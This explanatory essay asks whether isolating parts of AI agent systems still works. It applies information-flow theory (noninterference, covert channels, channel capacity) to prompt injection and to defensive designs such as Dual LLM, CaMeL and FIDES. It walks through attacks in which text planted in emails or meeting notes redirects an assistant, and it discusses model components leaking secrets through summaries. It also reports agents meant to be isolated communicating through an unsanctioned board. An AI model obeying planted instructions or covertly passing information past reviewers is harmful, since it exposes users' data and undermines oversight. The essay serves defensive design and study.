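# Does isolating the parts of an AI system still work when the parts are capable learners?

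## Isolation in software and what changes when the parts can learn

In computer security, isolation means dividing a system into parts and limiting what each part can read, change and send, so that a fault or break-in in one part stays there. Engineers developed it for ordinary programs, which follow instructions written in advance. Developers now apply it to systems built from language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text in response to what they receive. A language model may treat a sentence in a document as an order, can carry what it picked up in one task into the next, and often runs beside many copies of itself. Limits designed for a login program or a file server may not contain a language model as well.

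### An assistant that reads the mail

On its own, a language model only returns text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and lets it call tools, such as a calendar, a web browser or a mail client. Definitions vary, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gives a working one in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

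*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) works through ten cases, one of which is an assistant with access to its owner's mailbox. The owner asks it to tell their regular collaborators about next week's vacation. The assistant searches recent mail and meetings to identify them, then writes to them. For this it has to read the mailbox and send mail in the owner's name. But strangers can send mail to the owner too, and one of them could hide a passage in a message telling the assistant to collect sensitive messages and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the stranger gets the messages without guessing a password or finding a bug in the mail program, because the assistant had permission for every step.

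This is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text planted in material it reads as if the text were an instruction. Attackers can use it to do more than steal secrets. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also list messaging a coworker in the owner's name to ask for approval of a security-sensitive action, and deleting mail the owner needed to see. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", traces the theft to the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these stops the theft but makes the agent somewhat less useful. It does not rule out the other attacks, since an assistant that cannot send messages could still delete them.

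Such attacks have worked on real products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing with one particular user request, it succeeded half the time. The email read like routine office correspondence. Filtering out such an email is roughly the same problem as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. It still recommends designing the system to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, which is an argument for dividing the system into parts.

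### Why engineers divide systems

The standard example from conventional software is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. *Parallax* (2026) recounts how Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split it into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged process that communicate through a defined interface. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process still cannot perform the privileged operations. The general rule, called least privilege, is to give each part only the permissions its job needs. For the mailbox, this would mean that one model reads the mail but cannot send any, while another decides what to send without reading strangers' messages.

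This kind of division can protect confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means keeping secrets from those not entitled to them, and it fails when a private message reaches a stranger. Integrity means keeping untrusted material from influencing decisions, and it fails when the stranger's text determines what the assistant does. The forwarding attack breaks integrity first and confidentiality as a result. Deleting the message breaks only integrity.

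Sealing every part off completely would protect the system. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as separation into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible". A mailbox assistant isolated this way would be useless, since it has to receive mail and send replies. A useful design therefore deliberately leaves some routes open, called permitted channels, such as the summary that a mail-reading model passes to a mail-sending model.

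In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how a customer could give private data to someone else's program without it leaking the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would work if it also kept no memory between uses, but Lampson called that rule "quite impractical", because even the basic services of an operating system can leak. Data can leak through channels with a legitimate purpose, such as the bill for the service, or through covert channels, which were never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could limit the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would be much harder.

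The permitted channels between language models tend to carry much more information than a bill. A one-paragraph summary sent through the mailbox has room for hundreds of bits, even at a cautious one bit per letter, and the task requires someone or something to read it.

The most familiar way to isolate software is a sandbox. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a controlled environment that restricts an untrusted program to an essential set of permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. Developers often run code written by an agent in one. A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but it doesn't prevent an assistant that is allowed to send email from sending one it shouldn't.

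### How a language model differs from a software module

In a conventional system, programmers fix in code which part calls which. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that an agent works out its next step as it goes, from text that mixes instructions with things it has read. Three properties of language models are particularly relevant to isolation: they may treat any text as an instruction, they adapt during repeated use, and they share their training with other instances.

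**A language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction.** Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a form field and the database ran it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which mark the field's contents as data that the database can never run. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix may exist for language models. A model predicts what comes next from a single run of text, which has no separate place for commands. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with less authority can trick into misusing its own authority.

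Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, make the same point by comparing agents with an operating system, which keeps each process out of the others' memory. In the always-on personal agents they studied, the owner's request, the installed add-ons and the contents of files all sit in one shared stretch of text. David C's argument, which rests on how the models work, undercuts the assumption that material becomes harmless by crossing an interface. OpenSSH's monitor can reject any request that is not on its list, but a model that receives a summary receives more text, which it may also follow as instructions. The argument does not establish how often attacks succeed, and training can lower that rate considerably.

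**The component adapts during use.** The numerical weights inside a deployed model usually stay fixed, so the agent learns through changes to the text it carries along, such as the conversation so far, its notes and its stored memory. An attacker can manipulate that text gradually. The Frontier Model Forum calls this memory poisoning and contrasts it with attacks on static code, since it exploits the agent's ability to "learn and remember". False information can then keep affecting decisions long after the message that introduced it is gone. Niu and colleagues found that the agents they examined keep memory in plain files with no integrity check or access control, and load those files as authoritative every time they start.

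Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, because a program with memory can collect data in one call and leak it in a later one. An assistant that remembers its owner's habits breaks this rule by design. It also adapts within a single task. When a connection times out, a conventional program does whatever its programmer wrote for that case. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may change the details of the request, split it in two or switch to another tool, so that the next attempt no longer looks like the first. This flexibility is useful in an assistant, but a control that recognises only repeated requests can miss the new attempt.

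Security in layers depends on the layers not failing in the same place at the same time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a shared model undermines this, because instances with the same training will tend to miss the same flaws when checking code as when writing it.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put a number on the overlap. They had copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and measured how far the copies went wrong on the same questions. The correlation between the errors of any two copies was about 0.70, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical mistakes. If N forecasters have pairwise error correlation ρ, they are worth

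N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies therefore count for about 1.4 forecasters, and so would a thousand, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. The copies were not simply following one another's bets: in separate runs without a market, same-model pairs across four model families still averaged 0.68. Pairs from different families averaged 0.40. Training seems to be part of the cause. In one pair of 70-billion-parameter models, a stage that teaches the model which of two answers people prefer raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75.

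In the mailbox example, suppose that the model reading the mail and a second model checking its work each miss one planted instruction in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss the same one 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.70, that rises to 7.3%, and most of the checker's benefit is gone. The 0.70 comes from questions about common misconceptions, which may inflate it, and the correlation is unlikely to be the same for planted instructions or for the much larger models now in use. The evidence that models' errors are correlated is stronger than the evidence for how strongly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found correlated errors across many models, with stronger correlations among models from the same company and among larger models, so using a checker from another developer helps but doesn't solve the problem.

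Programs written by different people do not fail independently either. In the 1980s Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of one program failed together more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus that found substantial shared failure among 48 versions written by AI coding agents. Copies of one model differ from human-written programs in that they always have a common origin.

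### Three questions and four kinds of evidence

Whether isolation still works is really three questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Can outside data cross the boundary and take control? In the mailbox example, can a stranger's email determine what the assistant sends and to whom? The adversary is a person outside the system, and the models themselves may be working as intended.

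The separated parts might coordinate or pass on information themselves, without an outsider's involvement. The model that reads the mail might include something private in its summary, in a form that the other model picks up and a human reviewer does not. NIST's *covert channel* entry describes a channel between "two cooperating entities". With ordinary programs, somebody had to arrange the cooperation by writing or controlling both ends. Two copies of one model start out with much in common, but making the same mistakes is very different from cooperating, and the forecasting result is not evidence that they would cooperate.

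The boundaries between parts can fail because sandboxes and permission checks are themselves software, with bugs and forgotten openings. The Frontier Model Forum separates deterministic controls, such as a fixed rule on which network addresses an agent can reach, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text. Persuasion cannot change a fixed rule, but the rule works only where someone has applied it, and only as well as the code that enforces it. Niu and colleagues tested malicious plugins, add-ons that load into the same process as the agent's own control software. The plugins succeeded every time on every platform without added defences, whichever model was running. Nothing separated them from the control software, so the model's good behaviour made no difference.

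Proofs and benchmarks provide different kinds of evidence on these questions, and the two are easy to confuse. A proof establishes that inputs of a stated sort cannot have a stated effect. For example, a proof of noninterference shows that changing a protected input makes no difference to what an observer on the other side can see. A proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, so it doesn't cover anything the description leaves out. A benchmark measures how often a fixed set of attacks works on particular systems. Niu and colleagues ran 406 such tasks on 15 combinations of platform and model and found success rates from 20% to 70%. Those rates are informative about the attacks tested, but we can infer little from them about an attacker who studies the defence first. A system can also score well and still be at risk because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, an agent may hold a permission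 that it never happens to use during the test.

Experiments can show what models are able to do under conditions a researcher has arranged, but not how often those conditions occur in practice. An incident shows that something can happen in a working system. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident is weak evidence of how often this happens, because METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, analysed only agents that had used an unsanctioned message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

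## What security theory proves about components of any ability

Proofs are the only evidence that can cover attacks nobody has tried yet, and the theory behind them is about fifty years old. When Lampson posed the confinement problem in 1973, he aimed to confine "an arbitrary program", regardless of how clever it was. The program might stop working under confinement, or the system might catch it trying to escape, but it must not be able to leak its customer's data.

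### Confinement and labels

Leaks call for this strictness partly because they are hard to notice. A customer may be able to spot a wrong answer, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Under Lampson's rules, a confined program may call another program only if the customer trusts the other program or the system confines it too. The customer must also determine everything that the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer works out the charge from a published price list, so the program can't use the number to send a message.

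Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave a general way to track information flows. Every piece of data gets a label, and an ordering of the labels determines where the data may go. The simplest version has two labels, public and secret, and lets public data flow into secret places but keeps secret data out of public ones. A richer example has medical, financial and criminal records, with eight labels, one for each combination of the three categories, including none. Data may move only to a place whose label includes all of the data's categories.

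These labels form a lattice, which means that any two of them have a lowest label above both and a highest label below both. If ⊔ stands for the lowest label above two others, the result of a computation f on the inputs a₁ to aₙ gets the label

label(a₁) ⊔ label(a₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ)

Denning made the combined label independent of the function f, so this rule is the same whether f adds two numbers or is a language model writing a summary. A summary of a medical file and a bank statement gets both labels, however well or badly the model processed them. This makes the rule cautious, since the summary keeps the medical label even if it contains no medical facts.

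Information can also flow without anyone copying it. Denning's example is the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts at a nonzero value. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the program skipped the assignment. Denning called this an implicit flow. A mailbox assistant that writes to a colleague only when a private message contains bad news also reveals something when it doesn't write. Designers still miss such flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found one in the label tracking of CaMeL, a recent agent design.

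### Noninterference

Labels are a mechanism, and a mechanism needs a definition of success. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the standard one, noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands w, delete every command that came from the first group G, and run what remains. Each user u in the second group must see the same output as before:

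output to u after w = output to u after w with G's commands deleted

The equation must hold for every possible sequence w. A "user" here can be a person or a program.

Much later work uses a simpler version that compares two runs. Split the input into a public part l and a secret part h, and write P(l, h) for the public output. Noninterference then requires

P(l, h) = P(l, h′) for all l, h and h′

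so that inputs that agree on their public part give the same public output. In the mailbox example, someone could replace every private message with a different one, and a stranger writing to the assistant would still get exactly the same reply.

The same equation covers integrity if h stands for the untrusted input and P for the decisions that need protection. A stranger's email could then contain anything without changing what the assistant does. *SPA* (2026), an agent design by Girrens and Wang, tracks one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness.

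Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ, and requiring identical outputs makes little sense. The probabilistic version requires the same distribution of outputs:

Pr[P(l, h) = o] = Pr[P(l, h′) = o] for every public output o

A security condition is much too weak if it requires only that the same outputs remain possible whatever the secret is. *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* (O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, 2006) describes a program that reads a secret number and publishes a 0 or a 1. It publishes 0 with probability 0.99 if the number is even and 0.01 if it is odd. Both outputs are always possible, but if odd and even numbers are equally likely, an observer who guesses "even" on seeing a 0 will be right 99% of the time. Under the same assumption, whether the number is odd or even is one bit of information, and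 a single output reveals about 0.92 bits of it.

### Why ability does not help

The central argument for isolating capable components comes from the words "for all" in these definitions. Suppose that the confined part knows a secret s and wants to get it out. It can choose its behaviour h by any rule it likes, so that h = f(s). The rule f might be a crude trick or the product of a superhuman intellect. But if P(l, h) is the same for every h, then

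P(l, f(s)) = P(l, f(s′))

for every pair of secrets and every rule f. A better rule only picks a different h from a set whose members all produce the same public output. Intelligence cannot break noninterference where it truly holds, because the definition has already allowed for the best possible choice.

A filter that looks for suspicious messages offers no comparable guarantee, because a more capable sender may write a message that the filter misses. Denning set a stricter standard in 1976 by requiring a secure system to withstand users who collaborate "in arbitrarily ingenious ways".

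The definition also assumes a well-informed adversary. O'Neill and colleagues let everyone on the secret side pool what they know, and they assume that observers on the public side may have read the program. Two copies of one model might share a private code from their training, but they would still need a channel to communicate with it.

But noninterference does not stop two copies from behaving alike, so the correlated errors that Begin and colleagues measured could occur even with perfect isolation. A confined component could also still make mistakes, which Lampson treated as a separate problem from leaking.

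O'Neill and colleagues point out that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it satisfies their definitions of the property, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Practical checks therefore err on the side of rejection. Theirs accepts only secure programs but rejects some harmless ones.

### When the confined part can react

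The argument above assumes that the confined part chooses its behaviour based only on the secret. In an interactive system, it can also respond to what it observes while the system runs, which can make a large difference if the system makes random choices. Wittbold and Johnson discovered this problem in 1990.

Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, distinguish two descriptions of security that sound equivalent. The first is that whatever the public side sees is consistent with every possible secret input. The second is that the secret side cannot send the public side a message. A system can satisfy the first and fail the second.

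In the theory's example, a program tosses a fair coin to get a bit x, either 0 or 1. It shows x to the secret side, then takes a bit y from the secret side and publishes x XOR y, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The public side never sees x. For any fixed y, the published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it reveals nothing about y. Even the probabilistic equation above holds if the secret side has to fix its inputs in advance.

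But the secret side sees the coin before it answers. If it wants to send the bit z, it can choose y = x XOR z, and the published bit becomes

x XOR (x XOR z) = z

The message always arrives without error, although the public side still can't work out y. The secret z was never an input to the program, so protecting the inputs did not protect z.

Security depends on the order of events. Clark and Hunt describe a secure version that takes y before showing the coin. O'Neill and colleagues get the same result by never showing the coin to the secret side. In both cases the arithmetic is unchanged, but the secret side can no longer react to the coin in time.

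Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was to protect the secret side's strategy, meaning the rule by which it chooses each input from everything it has seen so far. O'Neill and colleagues turned this into a definition for programs with random choices. For any two secret-side strategies σ and σ′, any fixed behaviour on the public side, and any public record t of inputs and outputs,

Pr[t when the secret side uses σ] = Pr[t when the secret side uses σ′]

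The coin program correctly fails this test. A system that passes is safe against a part that adapts during use, because the definition covers every way of adapting, including any that a model might learn halfway through the task.

Clark and Hunt proved that if a program is deterministic, checking fixed streams of inputs is enough to rule out leaks through strategies too. Their intuition is that a well-informed user could predict every output of such a program, so reacting to outputs gives no advantage over planning the inputs in advance. Agents built from language models are rarely deterministic because the models sample their words. Their components also often see the result of one step before taking the next, so a proof about these agents needs to cover strategies.

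The side that holds a secret can also leak it without meaning to. Clark and Hunt describe a shopper, Alice, who gives a website her card number and receives a "special offer" code to type in later. The code is her card number, encrypted. When Alice enters it, the site decrypts it and sends the number to Bob. A proof that Bob's view is consistent with anything Alice might have typed would be correct, but it would not protect her. A helpful language model that returns whatever reference code a tool has given it can unintentionally leak information in much the same way.

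### Joining secure parts

Engineers would like to prove a system secure by proving that each of its components is secure. This does not work for some definitions of security, and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines when it does.

The coin program already shows how it can fail. It meets the weaker definition, since its public output is consistent with every secret input. A second program that receives a secret message, reads each coin toss and replies as described above also meets the definition, since it has no public output at all. But when the second program is connected to the coin program's secret side, the two together publish the message, because the loop between them lets the second program see each coin toss before it replies.

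Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved a conjecture of McCullough's that noninterference survives when secure parts are joined without feedback, which confirmed that feedback loops cause the problem. They also gave a method of joining parts that preserves noninterference even with feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, had described a stronger property, called restrictiveness, that survives without a special method of joining parts. When systems that each have it are connected, the combined system has it too.

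A reader model that only passes summaries forward is therefore easier to reason about than two models that question each other. If components do converse, the designer has to choose a security property that is known to hold after they are combined. Tests are needed to find out how often combined agents fail in practice.

### Flows outside the description

A component's ability matters again wherever the mathematical model omits something the real system does. Denning's model explicitly excludes covert channels. Goguen and Meseguer leave out anything users learn from each other outside the system. They also note that besides proving a design secure, someone must show that the running code matches it. O'Neill and colleagues leave out timing, although they say their model could include it. Girrens and Wang, writing fifty years after Lampson, still exclude side channels in the hardware and software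 beneath the trusted part of their system.

These authors state what their proofs exclude, and the proofs hold within those limits. But a conventional program uses only the channels its programmer thought of, while a capable learner might find one that neither its developer nor the author of the proof had considered. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A faint channel may still be harmful because, as Lampson noted, a program can reliably send information through any effect it has on the system, however small, though this may take a long time.

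Small leaks can add up. *Securing interactive programs* (2012) found that programs secure under the usual assumptions can reveal whether an input was present, even while hiding its contents, and that when several programs run at once, such leaks can grow to expose the whole secret. Garby and colleagues make a similar point about information leaked by whether a run finishes. Most guarantees tolerate a leak of about one bit per run this way, which is minor for a single run. But if something outside the protected part of the system can restart the run any number of times, the per-run limit does little to limit the total leak.

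Steven Lipner's 1975 comment on Lampson's note concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to slow it unreasonably. To hide timing, for instance, each program would need its own virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, and users could still time the program with their watches.

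The definition of O'Neill and colleagues protects what arrives through the secret channel during a run, but not values stored in the program at the start, so a program that publishes a stored value counts as secure. Confidential information that a language model memorised in training resembles a stored value, so a proof of this kind would not cover it unless the designer modelled the training data as a secret input.

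### Deliberate exceptions

Strict noninterference also forbids things people want. A password check has to reveal whether a guess was right, which tells the guesser a little about the password. An assistant that announces its owner's vacation must release dates from a private calendar. Security researchers call such a release declassification. The corresponding exception for integrity is endorsement, in which a system starts treating untrusted data as trusted.

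Noninterference does not hold across an exception, so the useful question is whether anyone can abuse the exception. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands ask whether an attacker could use the release mechanism to extract more information than the designer intended. They found many answers in the research literature, whose goals did not fit together well.

One influential answer comes from Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*. A release is robust if someone who can influence the system learns no more than someone who can only watch it. In a simplified form, let O(s, a) be what an attacker observes when the secret is s and the attacker's own input is a. For all secrets s and s′ and all inputs a and a′,

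if O(s, a) = O(s′, a), then O(s, a′) = O(s′, a′)

If an attacker can't tell two secrets apart using one input, no other input will let the attacker do so. Checking this requires comparing four runs, according to lecture notes from the University of Oregon, while checking noninterference requires comparing two and ordinary correctness can be checked one run at a time.

Suppose the mailbox assistant sends the vacation dates to a fixed list of colleagues, whatever is in the inbox. That release is robust because a stranger's email cannot change what the assistant sends. If a model instead reads the inbox and decides which details a correspondent needs, the stranger can write an email that makes other details seem necessary. The same rule may permit both releases, but in the second case an attacker can influence how the assistant applies it.

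Robustness prevents an attacker from manipulating a release, but the designer must still decide whether the release is sensible. An assistant that always sends the entire mailbox to everybody is robust, because an attacker has nothing left to gain. Robustness also assumes that the attacker is separate from the component that holds the secret. If the component that writes the released text is itself the adversary, the designer needs another limit, and the most general one is a limit on the size of the channel.

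### How much a permitted channel can carry

A yes/no answer has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. A thousand of them carry at most 1,000 bits. In general, if S is the secret and Y is the message, and Y can take K different values, then

information about S in Y ≤ log₂ K

This holds for any sender and any receiver, whatever code they may have agreed on beforehand, even if the receiver chooses each question based on earlier answers. Like noninterference, the guarantee does not weaken as the components improve, although it allows some leakage and noninterference allows none.

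Free text is far roomier. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token can be any of 50,000, then an answer of exactly 100 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible values, and its ceiling is

100 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 100 × 15.6 ≈ 1,560 bits

One such paragraph therefore has a higher ceiling than a thousand yes/no answers.

| Permitted message | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 bit |
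| One choice from a list of eight | 3 bits |
| 1,000 yes/no answers | 1,000 bits |
| 100 tokens of free text, vocabulary of 50,000 | about 1,560 bits |

The calculation has to count everything the receiver can observe. If a component has three options (yes, no or silence), the ceiling for 1,000 questions rises to about 1,585 bits. If the receiver can also see how long each answer took, the ceiling is higher still, unless the system fixes the timing.

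If a secret has M equally likely values, a message with K possible values gives the receiver at most a K/M chance of guessing the secret. For a six-digit code, which has a million possibilities, one yes/no answer can raise the chance from one in a million to at most two in a million, so the code is still very well protected. Twenty answers have 2²⁰ possible combinations, slightly more than a million, so they could reveal the code completely, and the limit on the channel's size alone no longer guarantees any protection.

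Some secrets are only one bit long, such as whether a company plans to accept a takeover offer or whether a patient has a disease. One bit can also be enough to compromise integrity. If an untrusted document can affect a single yes/no answer, it can only influence which of two actions the system takes, but one of them may be paying a fraudulent invoice, so the designer has to make sure that both are acceptable.

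The expected leak can be far smaller than the ceiling. The figure of 1,560 bits assumes that the sender can use any string of 100 tokens equally freely, including gibberish. Ordinary English is much more predictable. A hundred tokens come to perhaps 400 letters, which hold about 400 bits at the cautious rate of one bit per letter used for the mailbox summary. Most of those bits would concern the subject of the summary, and some would be random variation in wording that depends on no secret. An honest component might leak nothing. To approach the ceiling, a sender would have to use its whole message to encode the secret, and the receiver would have to know how to decode it.

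The lower figures describe typical behaviour, though, and only the ceiling limits a component that is trying to leak. This also makes the actual leak difficult to measure. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) defines it as the information an agent's response gives about a secret beyond what the policy allows. Its tests search for an exact marker string planted in the secret. Finding the marker proves a leak, but a response without it may still paraphrase the secret.

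## How agent designs keep untrusted data away from decisions

Since 2023, several groups have applied labels and narrow channels to agents built from language models. Their designs are easiest to compare using a single example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The assistant has to read the notes, and other people may have written in them.

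### Two models with a program between them

A sentence planted in the notes an ordinary agent reads could redirect everything the agent does. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. A planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, passes work between them, runs the tools and stores the results in variables. The planner sees the variables' names but not their contents.

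For Bob's document, the process would go like this:

1. The planner requests the notes from the last meeting. The controller fetches them, stores them as $VAR1 and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner has the quarantined model look in $VAR1 for the name of the document. The controller stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The planner has the quarantined model look for Bob's address, which becomes $VAR3.
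4. The planner requests the document named in $VAR2, and the controller stores the file as $VAR4.
5. The planner orders an email to $VAR3 with $VAR4 attached. The controller fills in the actual address and file, and sends it.

A planted instruction to delete the user's mail now reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything. Willison assumed this model might "go rogue at any moment", so the protection does not depend on how well the model resists injection.

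The quarantined model's answers must not reach the planner as free text, because a hijacked model could write a new injection into its answer. Willison allowed an exception for answers limited to a fixed set of categories, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". The controller can show the planner such an answer after checking that it is in the set, because none of the permitted answers contains an instruction.

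Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The user is also exposed, because the controller may display a summary from the quarantined model that contains a planted request to paste private data into some website.

### What a false address gets past

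The two-model pattern protects the control flow (which actions the agent takes and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that go into those actions). Researchers at Google DeepMind used the request about Bob to point this out in 2025, and Willison accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner issues the same five steps as before, but the document goes to the attacker. The planner can't detect the substitution because it never receives the address.

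The attacker may not need an injection. If someone replaces Bob's address in the notes with a different one, a quarantined model that ignores every planted instruction will still return the false address. Better training against injection would not help, because the model has correctly reported what the notes contain.

The other values are vulnerable in the same way. A false document name could make the agent send Bob a file that nobody meant to share. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends.

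### CaMeL: a plan in code and a history for every value

The DeepMind researchers' own design, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The planner writes its whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of the Python language, before any model reads the notes. For Bob's document the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
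title    = ask_quarantined("Which document does Bob want?", notes, Text)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, Email)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attach=document)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools. It also tags every value with its sources and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. Other people can write in the notes, so `notes` is untrusted, and so is `address`, which the program derives from `notes`. The interpreter follows Denning's approach of combining the tags of all the inputs, and neither model takes part in this step.

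Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, the policy always allows reading mail but allows sending it only to a trusted recipient. If the user has already approved the address in the notes, the email goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

CaMeL's interpreter tracks where an address came from but can't tell whether it is false, so it also stops an email to the real Bob if his address appears only in the notes. When an attacker could have written the source, the interpreter can leave the decision to someone who knows Bob. This works only if people read the approval requests, and CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users who get too many may stop paying attention. They also acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies.

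Checking the recipient also leaves the document unprotected. Suppose Bob is a trusted contact and has written the name of the company's salary file in the notes. Bob passes the check, and the agent sends him the salary file. A stricter policy could use the reader tags to release a file only to someone who may already read it. That would protect the salary file, but it would stop many honest requests, because people often ask for a document when they can't open it.

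Writing the plan first improves privacy because the company that runs the planner never receives the notes or the document. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model could do it on the user's own computer.

However, the planner can respond to the notes only through branches it wrote in advance. Those branches can also leak information, so CaMeL has a stricter mode that tags control flow as well. The protection is also designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an injection passes from one CaMeL agent to another in a message that the second agent's planner reads directly.

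CaMeL checks each action when the agent reaches it, so a long task may run almost to the end before a policy stops it. It is also hard to write a CaMeL policy that covers the whole run, such as one requiring that every incident ticket eventually be closed. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program starts. It converts the plan into a map of all the steps the program could take, then uses a standard verification tool to search the map for violations. Under a rule against emailing any address that the quarantined model extracted, CaMeLoT would reject the plan for Bob's document before the agent opened the notes. It would then show the planner the forbidden path so that the planner could try to repair the plan. Checking whether a particular address is on the contact list still has to wait until the program runs.

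### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

CaMeL's planner sees none of the results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that shows the planner whatever results are safe for it to see. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses an action, looks at the result and chooses the next one.

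Every message in FIDES carries a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. The conversation also has a label, which combines the restrictions of everything in it. If the planner read the notes directly, the conversation would become untrusted, and a policy could then bar the agent from sending email for the rest of the task.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If a piece of data would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Other data stays visible. For example, the planner might see the time the mail server recorded for an incoming email, but only variable names in place of the subject and body.

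The planner can send hidden text to a quarantined model and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or free text. Constrained decoding then prevents the model from answering in any other form. FIDES adds the form to the answer's label and orders the forms by how much information they can carry. A policy can let the planner act on an untrusted yes/no answer, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, but not on an untrusted paragraph.

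Costa and colleagues use a definition that shows when such answers are necessary. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is d. The task is data independent if

there is a sequence π such that π ∈ S(d) for every possible d

Sending Bob his document qualifies because the same five steps work whatever the notes contain, as long as variables stand in for the details. "Do whatever Bob asked for at the meeting" does not, because the right action might be to send a file or to book a room, and the planner has to determine which.

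FIDES can have the quarantined model pick from a list of permitted actions and then reveal the choice to the planner. An attacker who controls the notes can cause a wrong choice but can't add an action to the list. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of the version they tested because most of the test tasks did not need them.

### The checks before an action

FIDES has two basic policies. The first covers consequential actions, such as sending email, and requires that both the decision to act and all the arguments come from trusted data. The second covers secrecy. If R is the set of people who will receive some data and S is the set of people allowed to read it, the policy requires

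R ⊆ S

When the agent combines data from several sources, S contains only the people allowed to read all of them. Suppose that the user, Bob and Carol may read the notes, but only the user and Bob may read the document. The agent found the file through the notes, so for that file

S = {user, Bob, Carol} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user, Bob}

An email to Bob has R = {Bob} and passes without user confirmation. An email to a stranger fails, however persuasive the planted text. The secrecy policy doesn't prevent the injection, and an attacker could still get the document sent to someone entitled to read it. Used alone, the policy on consequential actions would let the agent release secrets, but only through a form of robust declassification.

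The policy on consequential actions, if applied strictly, would block the email even to the real Bob, because his address came from the notes. FIDES lets designers relax the policy for individual arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted data in the message body.

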